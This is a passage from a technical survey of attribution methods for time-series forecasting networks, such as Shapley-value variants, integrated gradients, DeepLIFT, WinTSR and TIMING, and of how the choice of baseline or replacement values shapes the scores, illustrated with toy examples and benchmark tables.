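TempShap, published in October 2026, explains the model's error, while the other methods explain its output. It defines $v(S)$ as the negative squared difference between the true value and the forecast made from the readings in $S$. A positive score means the reading made the forecast more accurate.

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the toy model's output of 3 was a forecast and the true value was 2. The baseline forecast of 0 has a squared error of 4 and the full forecast has a squared error of 1, so the two readings share an improvement of 3. If the reading of 3 goes in first, it reduces the error by 3, and the reading of 2 adds nothing. If the reading of 2 goes in first, it removes the whole error of 4, and the reading of 3 then increases the error by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives a score of 1 for the reading of 3 and 2 for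 the reading of 2. The reading of 2 now ranks higher because it did more to make the forecast accurate, even though the reading of 3 had more influence on the forecast itself.

This calculation needs the true value, so it can't explain a forecast until that value is known. It suits developers who want to know which inputs help their model.

TempShap treats each reading as a player and scores it separately for every forecast hour. On the Jena weather data, with 24 hourly steps of 14 variables and a 24-hour forecast, that makes 8,064 scores for one window. Zhao and colleagues condense them into two curves for each variable, one showing when in the input window the variable matters and the other how much it matters for each forecast hour.

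The test of the first curve used artificial data in which one variable mattered around position 9 of a 24-step window and another around position 17. PAX-TS disturbs readings locally without forming subsets.

| Method | Estimate for position 9 | Estimate for position 17 | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 9.4 | 16.4 | 111,000 | 0.5 s |
| PAX-TS | 9.4 | 15.2 | 111,000 | 0.7 s |
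| GroupSegment-SHAP | 13.0 | 11.5 | 800 | 64.2 s |
| WindowSHAP | None | None | 25,000 | 0.2 s |

WindowSHAP has no estimates because its players here were blocks of time containing all the variables. The timings show that scoring single readings can be practical, at least for a small network on a fast graphics card. TempShap used only six orders per window, which was enough to locate the important stretch, although individual scores were still noisy.

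The results on real data were less striking. Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM, a transformer and DLinear on each of three data sets: weather in Jena, hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and daily exchange rates. In all nine cases, the average position of the most important variable's influence was between 11.4 and 14.3, compared with 11.5 for a completely flat curve. Most of the curves were nearly flat, so the variable usually mattered about equally throughout the window. A variable's influence also rose and fell across forecast steps instead of steadily fading.

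They also removed readings in order of their scores to see how quickly accuracy fell, and did the same with readings ranked by the effect of removing each one alone. TempShap's ranking did better in 26 of 27 runs when the removed readings were replaced with averages, but in only 11 when they were replaced with estimates based on the remaining readings. The evidence for TempShap's accuracy on real data therefore depends heavily on how removed readings are replaced.

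### Training a network to output the scores

Sampling has to start again for every new forecast. *FastSHAP (2021)* avoids this by training a second network to estimate Shapley values. Computing correct values to train on would take far too long, so the network is trained to minimize a version of Kernel SHAP's regression error instead. It can then estimate the values for a new input in a single run, orders of magnitude faster than methods that start again each time.

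ShapTST, from January 2025, builds on this idea for time series with a single transformer that learns to output Shapley-style scores together with its prediction. Its developers report predictions competitive with those of other models, much faster explanations, and more resistance to noisy data. They think the training also helps the model focus on the readings that matter, which could improve its forecasts.

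ShapTST would suit a hospital monitor that has to explain every alarm immediately, but it doesn't help anyone whose model is already in use, because it has to be trained from the start to produce the scores. The SHAPformer model of Hertel and colleagues also needs special training, but it still calculates its scores by running the model with inputs missing. ShapTST instead predicts its scores, and these could be least reliable on unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want explained. Drawing more samples reduces the error of a sampled estimate, but not of a learned score. A user can still check the learned scores by comparing them with a long sampling run on the same model for a few windows, including some unusual ones.

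## How do gradient-based methods score the inputs?

Gradient-based methods usually need far fewer model runs than estimating Shapley values, which can take thousands for one window. The gradient of an output with respect to a reading is the rate at which the output changes when that reading changes slightly. PyTorch already computes gradients to train a network. One backward pass, which works through the layers from the output to the input, gives the gradients for all 672 readings of a window.

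### The gradient at the actual input

In a deep network, the gradient is the closest equivalent to a weight in a linear model. Suppose a toy model outputs the larger of its two readings, 3 and 2. Slightly increasing the 3 raises the output by the same amount, while slightly changing the 2 has no effect, so the gradients are 1 and 0. The input times gradient method multiplies each gradient by its reading, giving scores of 3 and 0.

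Both methods are cheap, but they can miss an important reading entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network built with ReLU predicts a machine's risk of failure, $f(x)$, from how far it has overheated, $x$. The predicted risk rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and so is input times gradient. But without the overheating the risk would have been 0, so the reading should get a score of 1.

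A unit is saturated when it has reached the flat part of its activation curve. Saturation is a serious problem for fault detection because the extreme readings that engineers are often looking for are also the most likely to cause it.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients solves this problem by using gradients from the whole path between the baseline and the input. The score of reading $i$ is

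$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. All the readings change together, so at $\alpha=0.5$ each one is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front of it is the difference between the reading's actual value and its baseline value.

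For the overheating machine with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the change in the model's output.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points. A simple version uses evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k-1/2}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

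With five points, only two fall clearly on the rising half of the curve, and the machine's score is 0.8. With 25 points, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 gradient evaluations as the usual number. Unlike the sampling error in Shapley values, users can detect this numerical error by adding up the scores, which should total 1.

The number of gradient evaluations doesn't depend on the number of readings. A window of 672 readings might need 50, whereas trying one order of the readings for Shapley values takes 673 model runs. However, each gradient evaluation includes a backward pass and explains only one output. Explaining all 24 hours of a forecast would take 1,200 evaluations, while the 673 runs for a Shapley order cover all 24 hours. Captum's *FAQ* suggests explaining a sum of outputs where that makes sense, but then opposite effects on different hours can cancel.

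Memory can also be a problem because Captum copies the input for every point on the path. With 50 points, 100 windows become 5,000. Users can process the copies in smaller batches, which takes longer, or use fewer points, which makes the scores less accurate.

### Why integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree

In the toy model, the path runs straight from (0, 0) to (3, 2). At every point after the start, the first reading is larger than the second, so the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 0 = 0, whereas the Shapley values are 2 and 1.

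To see how integrated gradients and Shapley values can both be additive, imagine the model's output as the height of a hill, with the first reading as the distance east and the second as the distance north. Both methods start at the baseline, at height 0, and end at the input, at height 3. They credit each gain in height to the reading whose change produced it, so the credits sum to 3. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, while Shapley values average the credits from two routes that change one reading at a time.

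| Route | Credit to the reading of 3 | Credit to the reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (integrated gradients) | 3 | 0 |
| East, then north | 3 | 0 |
| North, then east | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the two routes along the edges (Shapley values) | 2 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 3 because all the routes start and end at the same points, but they pass through different points in between. Only the route that goes north first passes through (0, 2), where the 3 is missing and the 2 determines the output. Shapley values therefore give the second reading some credit as a backup. Integrated gradients gives it none, because the second reading is never the larger one on the diagonal.

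Integrated gradients can be unstable when a model takes the maximum of two almost equal readings. Suppose two thermometers show 3.0 and 2.9 degrees. Their integrated gradients scores are 3.0 and 0. If the second thermometer then rises to 3.1, the scores become 0 and 3.1, while the Shapley values only move from 1.55 and 1.45 to 1.5 and 1.6. Neighbouring readings in a time series are often this close, so a heat map for a network with max-pooling layers could highlight one hour today and the neighbouring hour tomorrow because of a tiny change in the readings.

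Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Shapley values depend on mixtures of the input and the baseline, some of which, such as a window with every second reading at zero, may be very different from anything in the training data. They suspect that the model's output for such mixtures could distort the scores.

The formal properties don't settle which method is better. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to interchangeable readings with equal values. But they acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can satisfy the same requirements. Both methods are additive, give zero to a reading that the model ignores, and give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function.

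The choice should therefore depend on the question. Shapley values are more informative if an engineer wants to know what would happen without a sensor, because they account for the backup. Integrated gradients is more suitable for finding which readings the output responded to as the whole window moved away from the baseline.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also handles saturation but doesn't need a path. It compares two complete runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on a reference input, which is its name for the baseline. Captum's *DeepLift* describes a version that uses the "Rescale rule":

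1. Run the network on the input and the reference, and record the values going into and out of every non-linear unit.
2. For each of these units, divide the difference in its output by the difference in its input. This ratio is the unit's multiplier.
3. Work backwards from the output to the readings as in an ordinary gradient calculation, but use the multipliers in place of the units' gradients.
4. Multiply the result for each reading by the difference between that reading and its reference value.

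In the overheating example, the number going into the ReLU, $1-x$, is 1 for the reference and −1 for the input, a difference of −2. The number coming out falls from 1 to 0, a difference of −1. The multiplier is therefore −1 ÷ −2 = 0.5, although the gradient at the input is 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

DeepLIFT takes one forward and one backward pass for the input and reference together. Captum recommends it for large datasets because it is much faster than integrated gradients and gives attributions of comparable quality.

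DeepLIFT's drawback is that its scores can depend on how the network is implemented. Ordinary gradients obey the chain rule, so the total effect is the same however a calculation is divided into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's ratios don't always obey it, so two networks with identical outputs can get different scores.

DeepLIFT's scores for the toy model depend on which PyTorch function computes it. One function compares two separate values, and another finds the largest value in a list. Either works, but Captum's source code has a different DeepLIFT rule for each. For two separate values, it averages the effect of changing each reading before and after the other, as Shapley values do, which gives 2 and 1. For a list, it assigns the difference in output to the position of the largest value, which gives 3 and 0. A programmer could switch functions while tidying up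 the code and change the explanation without changing any forecast.

### DeepLiftShap

DeepLiftShap runs DeepLIFT with several references and averages the scores, so the explanation doesn't depend on a single artificial window. Which references to choose is a separate problem, but the calculation itself is simple. Suppose the toy model uses a max-pooling layer and there are two references:

| Reference | Output for the reference | Score of the 3 | Score of the 2 |
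|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average scores add up to 2, which is the prediction of 3 minus the average reference output of 1.

Captum's documentation describes DeepLiftShap as an approximation of SHAP values. Here the exact Shapley values, averaged over the same references, are 1.5 and 0.5, so the approximation misses the second reading's contribution. Adding references would make the scores depend less on any one of them, but it wouldn't remove this error, which comes from the max-pooling rule. According to the documentation, the method also assumes that inputs are independent, which is rarely true of neighbouring readings.

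The amount of computation grows with the number of references. Explaining 100 windows with 50 references requires processing 5,000 pairs of windows. The table compares this requirement with those of the other methods and is based partly on Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*.

| Method | Score in the overheating example (should be 1) | Toy model | Computation for one output |
|---|---|---|---|
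| Gradient | 0 | 1 and 0 | One forward and backward pass |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 3 and 0 | One forward and backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 3 and 0 | Usually 20 to 300 passes |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 3 and 0, or 2 and 1 | One pass for the input and reference together |
| DeepLiftShap | 1 | Depends on the references and the code | One such pass per reference |

### Which networks Captum can explain

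Integrated gradients works with any network whose output has a gradient. DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap are less flexible, because Captum needs a special rule for every type of non-linear unit. It has rules for these layers:

- ReLU and its relatives ELU, LeakyReLU, SELU, GELU and Softplus
- Sigmoid and Tanh, which squeeze any number into a fixed range
- Softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one
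- Max-pooling in one, two or three dimensions

Linear and convolutional layers don't need a rule, because their ordinary gradients give the right differences. If a network contains a non-linear layer that isn't on the list, such as SiLU, Captum uses its ordinary gradient without raising an error. Saturation can then hide a reading's effect again, and the scores may no longer add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Captum can return the size of this gap with the scores, so it is worth requesting.

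Captum's FAQ still warns that DeepLIFT won't work properly if a programmer applies ReLU as a function call instead of defining it as a layer. But the current source code has rules for many of these calls, including ReLU, multiplication and softmax, so the result may depend on the installed version. Using the same layer object twice in one network is also unsafe, and the code has an error message for this case.

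For time series, the biggest gap in Captum's DeepLIFT is recurrent networks. The most common kinds, LSTMs and GRUs, contain sigmoid and tanh units that saturate easily. PyTorch runs its built-in versions as single blocks, so Captum can't reach the units inside and uses the ordinary gradient for the whole block. The user still gets a full set of DeepLIFT scores, but Captum hasn't applied DeepLIFT's rules to the part of the network that handles time.

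Captum's documentation suggests building a custom LSTM with TorchScript, PyTorch's system for compiling models. But the FAQ rules out DeepLIFT for compiled models because they don't support the mechanism DeepLIFT relies on. A custom LSTM in ordinary PyTorch code should work better, provided it doesn't reuse the same layer object at every time step. Integrated gradients is simpler because it doesn't need access to the units. This difference could matter for KnowIt users who explain a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which contains a recurrent layer.

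Integrated gradients can fail with an error on a recurrent network. Nvidia's cuDNN library, which speeds up neural networks on graphics cards, can't compute gradients for these networks in evaluation mode, the normal setting for making predictions. Captum recommends turning cuDNN off. Switching the model to training mode also avoids the error, but it can activate dropout, which randomly disables units and so makes the scores random too.

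### Temporal integrated gradients

None of these methods accounts for the order of the readings. This matters for a hospital monitor that updates a patient's risk every hour, since a measurement taken at 4 a.m. could not have influenced the risk shown at 3 a.m.

Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, introduces temporal integrated gradients for this situation. For each time step $t$, the method works as follows:

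1. Remove all readings after $t$.
2. Keep all readings before $t$ at their actual values.
3. Move only the readings at $t$ from the baseline to their actual values, and average the gradients along the way.
4. Multiply each average by the distance that the reading travelled.

If $x_{[:t]}$ is the series up to time $t$, the baseline is the same series with only its last step replaced:

$$x'_{[:t]}=(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x'_t)$$

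The score of variable $i$ at time $t$ is then

$$\mathrm{TIG}_{t,i}=(x_{t,i}-x'_{t,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'_{[:t]}+\alpha(x_{[:t]}-x'_{[:t]})\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\,d\alpha$$

Enguehard scores a whole time step by adding up the scores of its variables and dividing the sum by the overall size of the scores.

In the toy model, the scores depend on which reading arrives first. If the 3 arrives before the 2, it raises the output from 0 to 3 and the 2 adds nothing, so the scores before normalisation are 3 and 0. If the 2 arrives first, it scores 2 and the 3 scores only 1. In this example, the method amounts to a Shapley calculation that uses a single order, from oldest to newest. Later readings get credit only for what they add to earlier ones, which suits monitoring, where the aim is to see what each new measurement changed.

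The method is less suited to fixed-window forecasts. When a model reads 24 hours and then forecasts tomorrow, all 24 readings are available, so there are no future readings to remove. Many such networks also can't accept a shorter window. Because the method cuts the series at $t$, it explains the model's output at $t$, not the final forecast.

Time Forward Tunnel, a related tool in Enguehard's library, removes future time steps in the same way but can apply any Captum method. With integrated gradients, it moves the entire remaining series from the baseline, not just the last step. The library can also return separate scores for the output at every time step, which show how a reading's importance changes for later outputs. For 48 hours of 32 variables, that would be 48 × 48 × 32 = 73,728 scores.

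### Scoring time steps before variables

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tackle a different problem. In their tests, attribution methods often found the right time steps but then gave high scores to nearly all the variables in them. Their solution, temporal saliency rescaling, adds two steps to an existing attribution method:

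1. Calculate the usual scores for the whole window.
2. Set all variables at one time step to zero and calculate all the scores again. The total absolute change in the scores is that time step's relevance. Repeat this for every time step.
3. At each time step whose relevance is above a chosen threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and measure the total change in the scores again. This is the variable's relevance.
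4. Multiply the two relevance values to get the final score.

In the third step of the published pseudocode, the comment describes hiding a variable at one time step, but the formula hides it at all of them. With the formula, a variable has the same relevance throughout the window, so the method could never show that temperature mattered in the morning and wind speed in the evening. Anyone using an implementation should check whether it follows the comment or the formula.

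Ismail and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 50 time steps and 50 variables, using a temporal convolutional network. They measured how well the scores identified the inputs that carried the signal, where 1 is perfect. Adding the two steps to plain gradients clearly improved the result, from 0.331 to 0.399 when the signal was always in the same place and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved, though both results were still far below 1.

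The computation is heavy because every change to the window requires a new set of scores. A window of 96 time steps and five variables could need 1 + 96 + 480 = 577 sets. Computing each set with integrated gradients at 50 points would then take 28,850 gradient evaluations for one output.

Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, remove most of this cost by comparing the model's outputs instead of its attribution scores. WinTSR, the method in tslens's example, keeps the two stages:

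1. Replace all variables at one time step with random values, and record the absolute change in the output. Repeat for every time step in the window, and normalise the results.
2. Replace one reading at a time, and record the absolute change in the output.
3. Multiply each reading's result by the result for its time step.

WinTSR therefore doesn't use gradients, although it was developed from a method that usually does. It needs 577 ordinary model runs for the same window, and these cover all forecast hours at once. The table shows the running times in minutes that Islam and Fox report. Feature ablation replaces one reading at a time, and rescaling uses integrated gradients.

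| Model | Feature ablation | Temporal saliency rescaling | WinTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.8 | 176 | 1.9 |
| MICN | 6.4 | 682 | 5.7 |
| SegRNN | 2.6 | 725 | 2.5 |
| iTransformer | 5.2 | 1,002 | 6.3 |
| CALF | 39.8 | Not run | 43.3 |

For iTransformer, WinTSR cut the time from almost 17 hours to about six minutes. Across the four models with both results, it was 93 to 290 times as fast.

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods by hiding the readings that each method ranked highest and measuring the effect on the output. They also tested keeping only those readings. WinTSR had the best average rank on electricity use, road traffic and hospital mortality data. This kind of test probably suits WinTSR, because it also scores readings by hiding them and measuring the effect on the output.

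Feature ablation came second on all three datasets and took about as long as WinTSR. In the electricity test with iTransformer, hiding the readings it ranked highest changed the forecast by 10.7 on the researchers' scale, compared with 12.7 for WinTSR. Integrated gradients did better than both on this test, at 16.1, but did worst of all the methods when the model kept only the top readings. WinTSR's extra stage therefore seems to help somewhat, but most of its advantage over the slow method comes from not recalculating attribution scores.

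The extra stage can't help much if the series has only one variable, because replacing a time step is then the same as replacing its single reading. Apart from the randomness and the normalisation, WinTSR just squares the feature ablation scores. This leaves the ranking unchanged but exaggerates the differences, so a reading with twice the effect gets four times the score.

### TIMING

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) changes the path used in integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients scales down every reading in the window by the same factor. Halfway along the path, readings of 10, 20 and 30 become 5, 10 and 15, so their ratios stay the same. The method therefore never tests how the model would respond if one part of the series no longer matched the rest. Jang and colleagues also worry that the scaled-down windows may be unlike anything in the training data.

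TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches of the series at their actual values while the rest shrinks:

1. Choose a point $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and multiply every reading by it.
2. Restore randomly chosen segments to their actual values. A segment is a run of consecutive readings of one variable. The default is 50 segments, each between 10 and 48 time steps long.
3. Calculate the gradients, and discard those of the restored readings.
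4. Repeat with other values of $\alpha$ and new random segments.
5. Average the remaining gradients for each reading, and multiply by the reading's actual value.

In symbols, a grid $M$ contains a 1 for each reading that shrinks and a 0 for each reading that keeps its value. The score of variable $d$ at time $t$ is

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}=x_{t,d}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\frac{\partial f\big(\alpha(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\;\middle|\;M_{t,d}=1\right]d\alpha$$

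The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell, and $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the average over random grids in which the reading being scored shrinks. Drawing a new grid at each point on the path avoids running integrated gradients many times. Jang and colleagues report 0.04 seconds per patient record on hospital data with 48 hours and 32 variables.

Unlike integrated gradients, TIMING isn't additive. In the toy model, treat each reading as its own segment with an even chance of keeping its value:

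- If both readings shrink together, the scores are 3 and 0, as before.
- If the 2 keeps its value while the 3 shrinks, the 3 affects the output only on the last third of the path, where it is larger than 2. It gets a score of 1.
- If the 3 keeps its value while the 2 shrinks, the 2 never affects the output and gets 0.

The 3 gets a score of 2, the average of 3 and 1, and the 2 gets a score of 0. These scores add up to 2, but the output is 3.

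Jang and colleagues designed their own test, which measured the total change in the prediction as they removed the highest-scoring readings one after another. When they replaced the removed readings with zeros, TIMING beat the best earlier method on all six real datasets, by between 1.0% (appliance data) and 109.8% (boiler faults). When they used averages instead, TIMING only tied with another gradient-based method on the hospital data.

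In another run of the test with zeros on the hospital data, integrated gradients scored 0.342. Keeping random single readings raised this to as much as 0.354, and keeping whole segments raised it to 0.366. Each figure had a standard error of about 0.02, so the benefit of segments is uncertain on this dataset. On Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset where the important inputs are known, TIMING was barely better than integrated gradients at finding them. Two methods that train a mask to hide readings did much better there, but one of them did far worse than most methods on a second artificial dataset.

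### What the adaptations give up

The next table uses a window of 96 time steps and five variables, a single output, and 50 points along the path for every method that follows one.

| Method | Computation | Shows direction of effect | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50 gradient evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 4,800 gradient evaluations | Yes | Not in general |
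| Temporal saliency rescaling with integrated gradients | Up to 28,850 gradient evaluations | No | No |
| WinTSR | 577 model runs | No | No |
| TIMING | 50 gradient evaluations | Yes | No |

Losing additivity may be acceptable for ranking readings, but it matters more to someone who wants to divide a forecast of 412.8 passengers into contributions. It also removes the easiest check for mistakes. If a developer added TIMING to NeuralForecast, the tutorial's additivity test could fail even when the code was correct, and turning the test off would mean it no longer caught real errors.

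## What should stand in for a missing reading?

An additive method divides the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, so changing the baseline changes the amount to divide. Methods that aren't additive also need replacement values, because they compare the input with a version with something missing. The toy model outputs the larger of two readings, 3 and 2, and its baseline has mostly been 0 for both. The table adds two other baselines.

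| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | −0.5 and −0.5 | −1 and 0 |

With a baseline of 2 and 2, the two methods agree. The second reading equals its baseline value, so replacing it changes nothing. It also no longer gets credit as a backup, because the baseline supplies the same backup. With a baseline of 4 and 4, the scores turn negative, although the model and the readings are unchanged. All three rows are correct, but each explains the output of 3 relative to a different baseline output (0, 2 or 4).

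In forecasting, none of these questions is the obvious one to ask. Higgs, Jones and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) that people often interpret a classifier's explanation relative to a well-defined "null" class, but a forecast of a continuous quantity has no equivalent. They list the baseline among the choices that can distort both the size and the direction of an attribution score.

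### Zeros and averages

Most explanation frameworks use a series full of zeros by default, according to *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026). What a zero means depends on whether it enters before or after scaling. Suppose hourly temperatures average 14 °C and hourly rainfall averages 0.2 mm:

| Where the zero enters | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 0 °C | No rain |
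| After subtracting the training average | 14 °C | 0.2 mm |
| After subtracting each window's own average | That window's average | That window's average |

Scaling can therefore improve or worsen a baseline. For temperature, it moves the baseline from freezing point, an odd stand-in for "no information", to 14 °C, which is a better one. For rain, the unscaled zero clearly means a dry hour. After scaling, the baseline is a constant drizzle, so a dry hour can get a score for being drier than that.

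*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses blood sugar as an example. A level of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor substitute for a missing measurement. And if a patient did have that level, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give it a score of zero, because the method multiplies by the distance from the baseline. An average baseline has the same problem when a reading equals the average. If the average temperature is 14 °C, and electricity demand is lowest at that temperature because people need neither heating nor cooling, then on a 14 °C day temperature gets a score of zero even though it explains the low forecast.

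Averages are also awkward baselines for series with a trend. If demand rose steadily from 100 to 500 units over the training period, the average is 300 and every recent reading is far above it. The scores mostly reflect why tomorrow's forecast is higher than it would have been years ago. Subtracting each window's own average removes this effect but makes the current level part of the baseline, as in NeuralForecast's airline example.

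Seasons cause a similar problem. A January day at 8 °C counts as cold against a yearly average of 14 °C, even if it is unusually mild for January. A baseline of typical values for the same month and hour would suit a seasonal series better, but the user would probably have to build it.

Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, chose their baselines by physical meaning. Their network reads 1.5 seconds of data from 37 pressure sensors on a wing section in a wind tunnel, and detects damage to the beam that holds it. They used integrated gradients with three baselines. The scores can give credit only for what the baseline leaves out:

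| Baseline | What it leaves out | What the scores can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, meaning no load from the airflow | Everything | Levels and fluctuations together |
| Each sensor's fluctuations without its average | The average levels | The effect of the levels |
| Each sensor's average, held constant | The fluctuations | The effect of the fluctuations |

An engineer who wants to know whether the network responds to vibration should use the last of these baselines. With the zero baseline, three neighbouring sensors at the front edge of the wing dominated the attributions in Franz and colleagues' example. The meaning of zero again depends on scaling, because they standardised every sample. A zero inserted after that step represents the sample's average pressure, not the absence of load.

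### Samples of real data

Another option is to fill the gaps with values from many real windows and average the results. Darts does this by default, using the model's training series. To save time, Unit8 suggests a smaller, "well-chosen" background, and Darts can also draw a random sample from the background.

Real samples avoid several of the problems with fixed values. Scaling makes no difference if the samples are scaled the same way as the input. For rainfall, most replacement hours are dry and a few are very wet, as in reality. Averaging over many windows also removes the blind spot at any single value, though it takes more computation.

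Trends and seasons remain a problem because a random background for a January forecast includes July windows, and for a growing series it includes levels the series passed years ago. The user can restrict the background to recent Januaries, but this changes the question from "why is demand high?" to "why is demand high for a January?" *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines on images, including random noise, blurred copies and training samples, and found none that was best overall.

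Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline along with the scores. A modelling library could help by printing the baseline under every heat map. The library already has this information, and readers of the plot are most likely to lack it.

### Why a window is harder than a table

Almost any swap of values in a window of hourly temperatures produces an impossible curve, whereas replacing one loan applicant's income with another's usually produces an unlikely but possible person.

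Suppose a model raises an alarm when the temperature changes by more than 3 degrees within an hour. The last five readings are 18.0, 18.2, 18.4, 18.6 and 18.8 °C, so there is no alarm. If we replace the middle reading with the average temperature, 14 °C, the temperature appears to fall by 4.2 degrees and then rise by 4.6, which sets off the alarm. The same happens with each of the other four readings. A method that replaces one reading at a time would therefore give all five a large score, even though the real readings don't set off the alarm.

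The problem comes from the jumps created by mixing real and replaced readings in one window, as Shapley methods also do. The average alone doesn't cause it, since a window set entirely to 14 °C sets off no alarm. Integrated gradients avoids these jumps if the baseline is smooth, although the curves along its path can still be unrealistic in other ways. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls such unrealistic inputs a critical flaw of methods that replace readings, because the model's output for them is unreliable.

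Filling the gap from the surrounding steps keeps the curve smooth but creates the opposite problem. The average of 18.2 and 18.6 is 18.4, the reading we removed. The input doesn't change, so the reading gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it. Every reading can look dispensable this way, although the five together may determine the forecast. Removing longer stretches helps, but the surrounding steps are then a poorer guide to what should fill the gap.

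A generative model can produce more varied replacements. *GRAIL* (2026) replaces parts of a series using a generator that takes the remaining parts into account, so that the result resembles real data. But more realistic replacements don't always give better scores. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared generated baselines with random noise on three image datasets and two types of classifier. The noise did better in tests that hide or restore the highest-scoring pixels. Time series might give a different result, but anyone proposing a generator for them should include this comparison.

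### Faithful to the model or to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether replacement values should depend on the readings that stay in place. Let $x_S$ be the known readings and $X_{\bar S}$ the replacements for the rest. The two options define the value of a subset $S$ differently:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

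Independent replacement draws the missing values from the background without regard to the known ones, while conditional replacement draws only values that plausibly occur alongside the known ones. The two methods are equivalent if the readings are independent of each other, but readings at neighbouring time steps rarely are.

For example, a model forecasts the temperature by repeating the latest reading. The last two hourly readings are both 18 °C, the average is 14 °C, and readings an hour apart have a correlation of 0.9. If only one of the two is known, the best linear estimate of the other is 14 + 0.9 × (18 − 14) = 17.6 °C.

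| | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither reading known | 14 | 14 |
| Value with only the latest known | 18 | 18 |
| Value with only the previous one known | 14 | 17.6 |
| Value with both known | 18 | 18 |
| **Shapley value of the latest reading** | **4** | **2.2** |
| **Shapley value of the previous reading** | **0** | **1.8** |

Conditional replacement gives the previous reading almost half the credit, even though the model ignores it, because that reading is a good predictor of the latest one. Critics consider this a plain error. Supporters reply that independent replacement relies on running the model on impossible inputs.

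Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement, which would make that ranking more useful to a rejected applicant. The faster fall is almost bound to happen, however, because setting a feature to its average is itself an independent replacement.

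Their second case was a search for genes that influence how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40, because it spreads credit over correlated genes, including some that the model had left out. But independent replacement could do about as well with a different type of regression, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Someone who cares more about the data than about a particular model can therefore change the model instead of the replacement method.

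Conditional replacement can even score a variable that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index, and the index still got a score because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. A bank could similarly get a score for ethnicity from a model that uses only postcodes, which would be a sign that postcode may be standing in for ethnicity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations can also find such substitutes.

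They recommend independent replacement for most explanations of models. That fits the purpose of a modelling library, but their evidence comes from linear models, where impossible inputs are harmless because each feature has the same weight for every input. A deep network's output for an impossible curve could be almost anything.

Unit8 warns Darts users that its explainer for scikit-learn-style models assumes independent features, and so misses the "indirect influence" that some past readings may have by influencing others. If a warm morning causes a warm noon and the model uses only the noon value, the morning gets no credit. Conditional replacement would give the morning some credit because the two readings are correlated. But correlation doesn't show which reading caused the other, so noon can also get credit that belongs to the morning. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions are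 causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state these assumptions.

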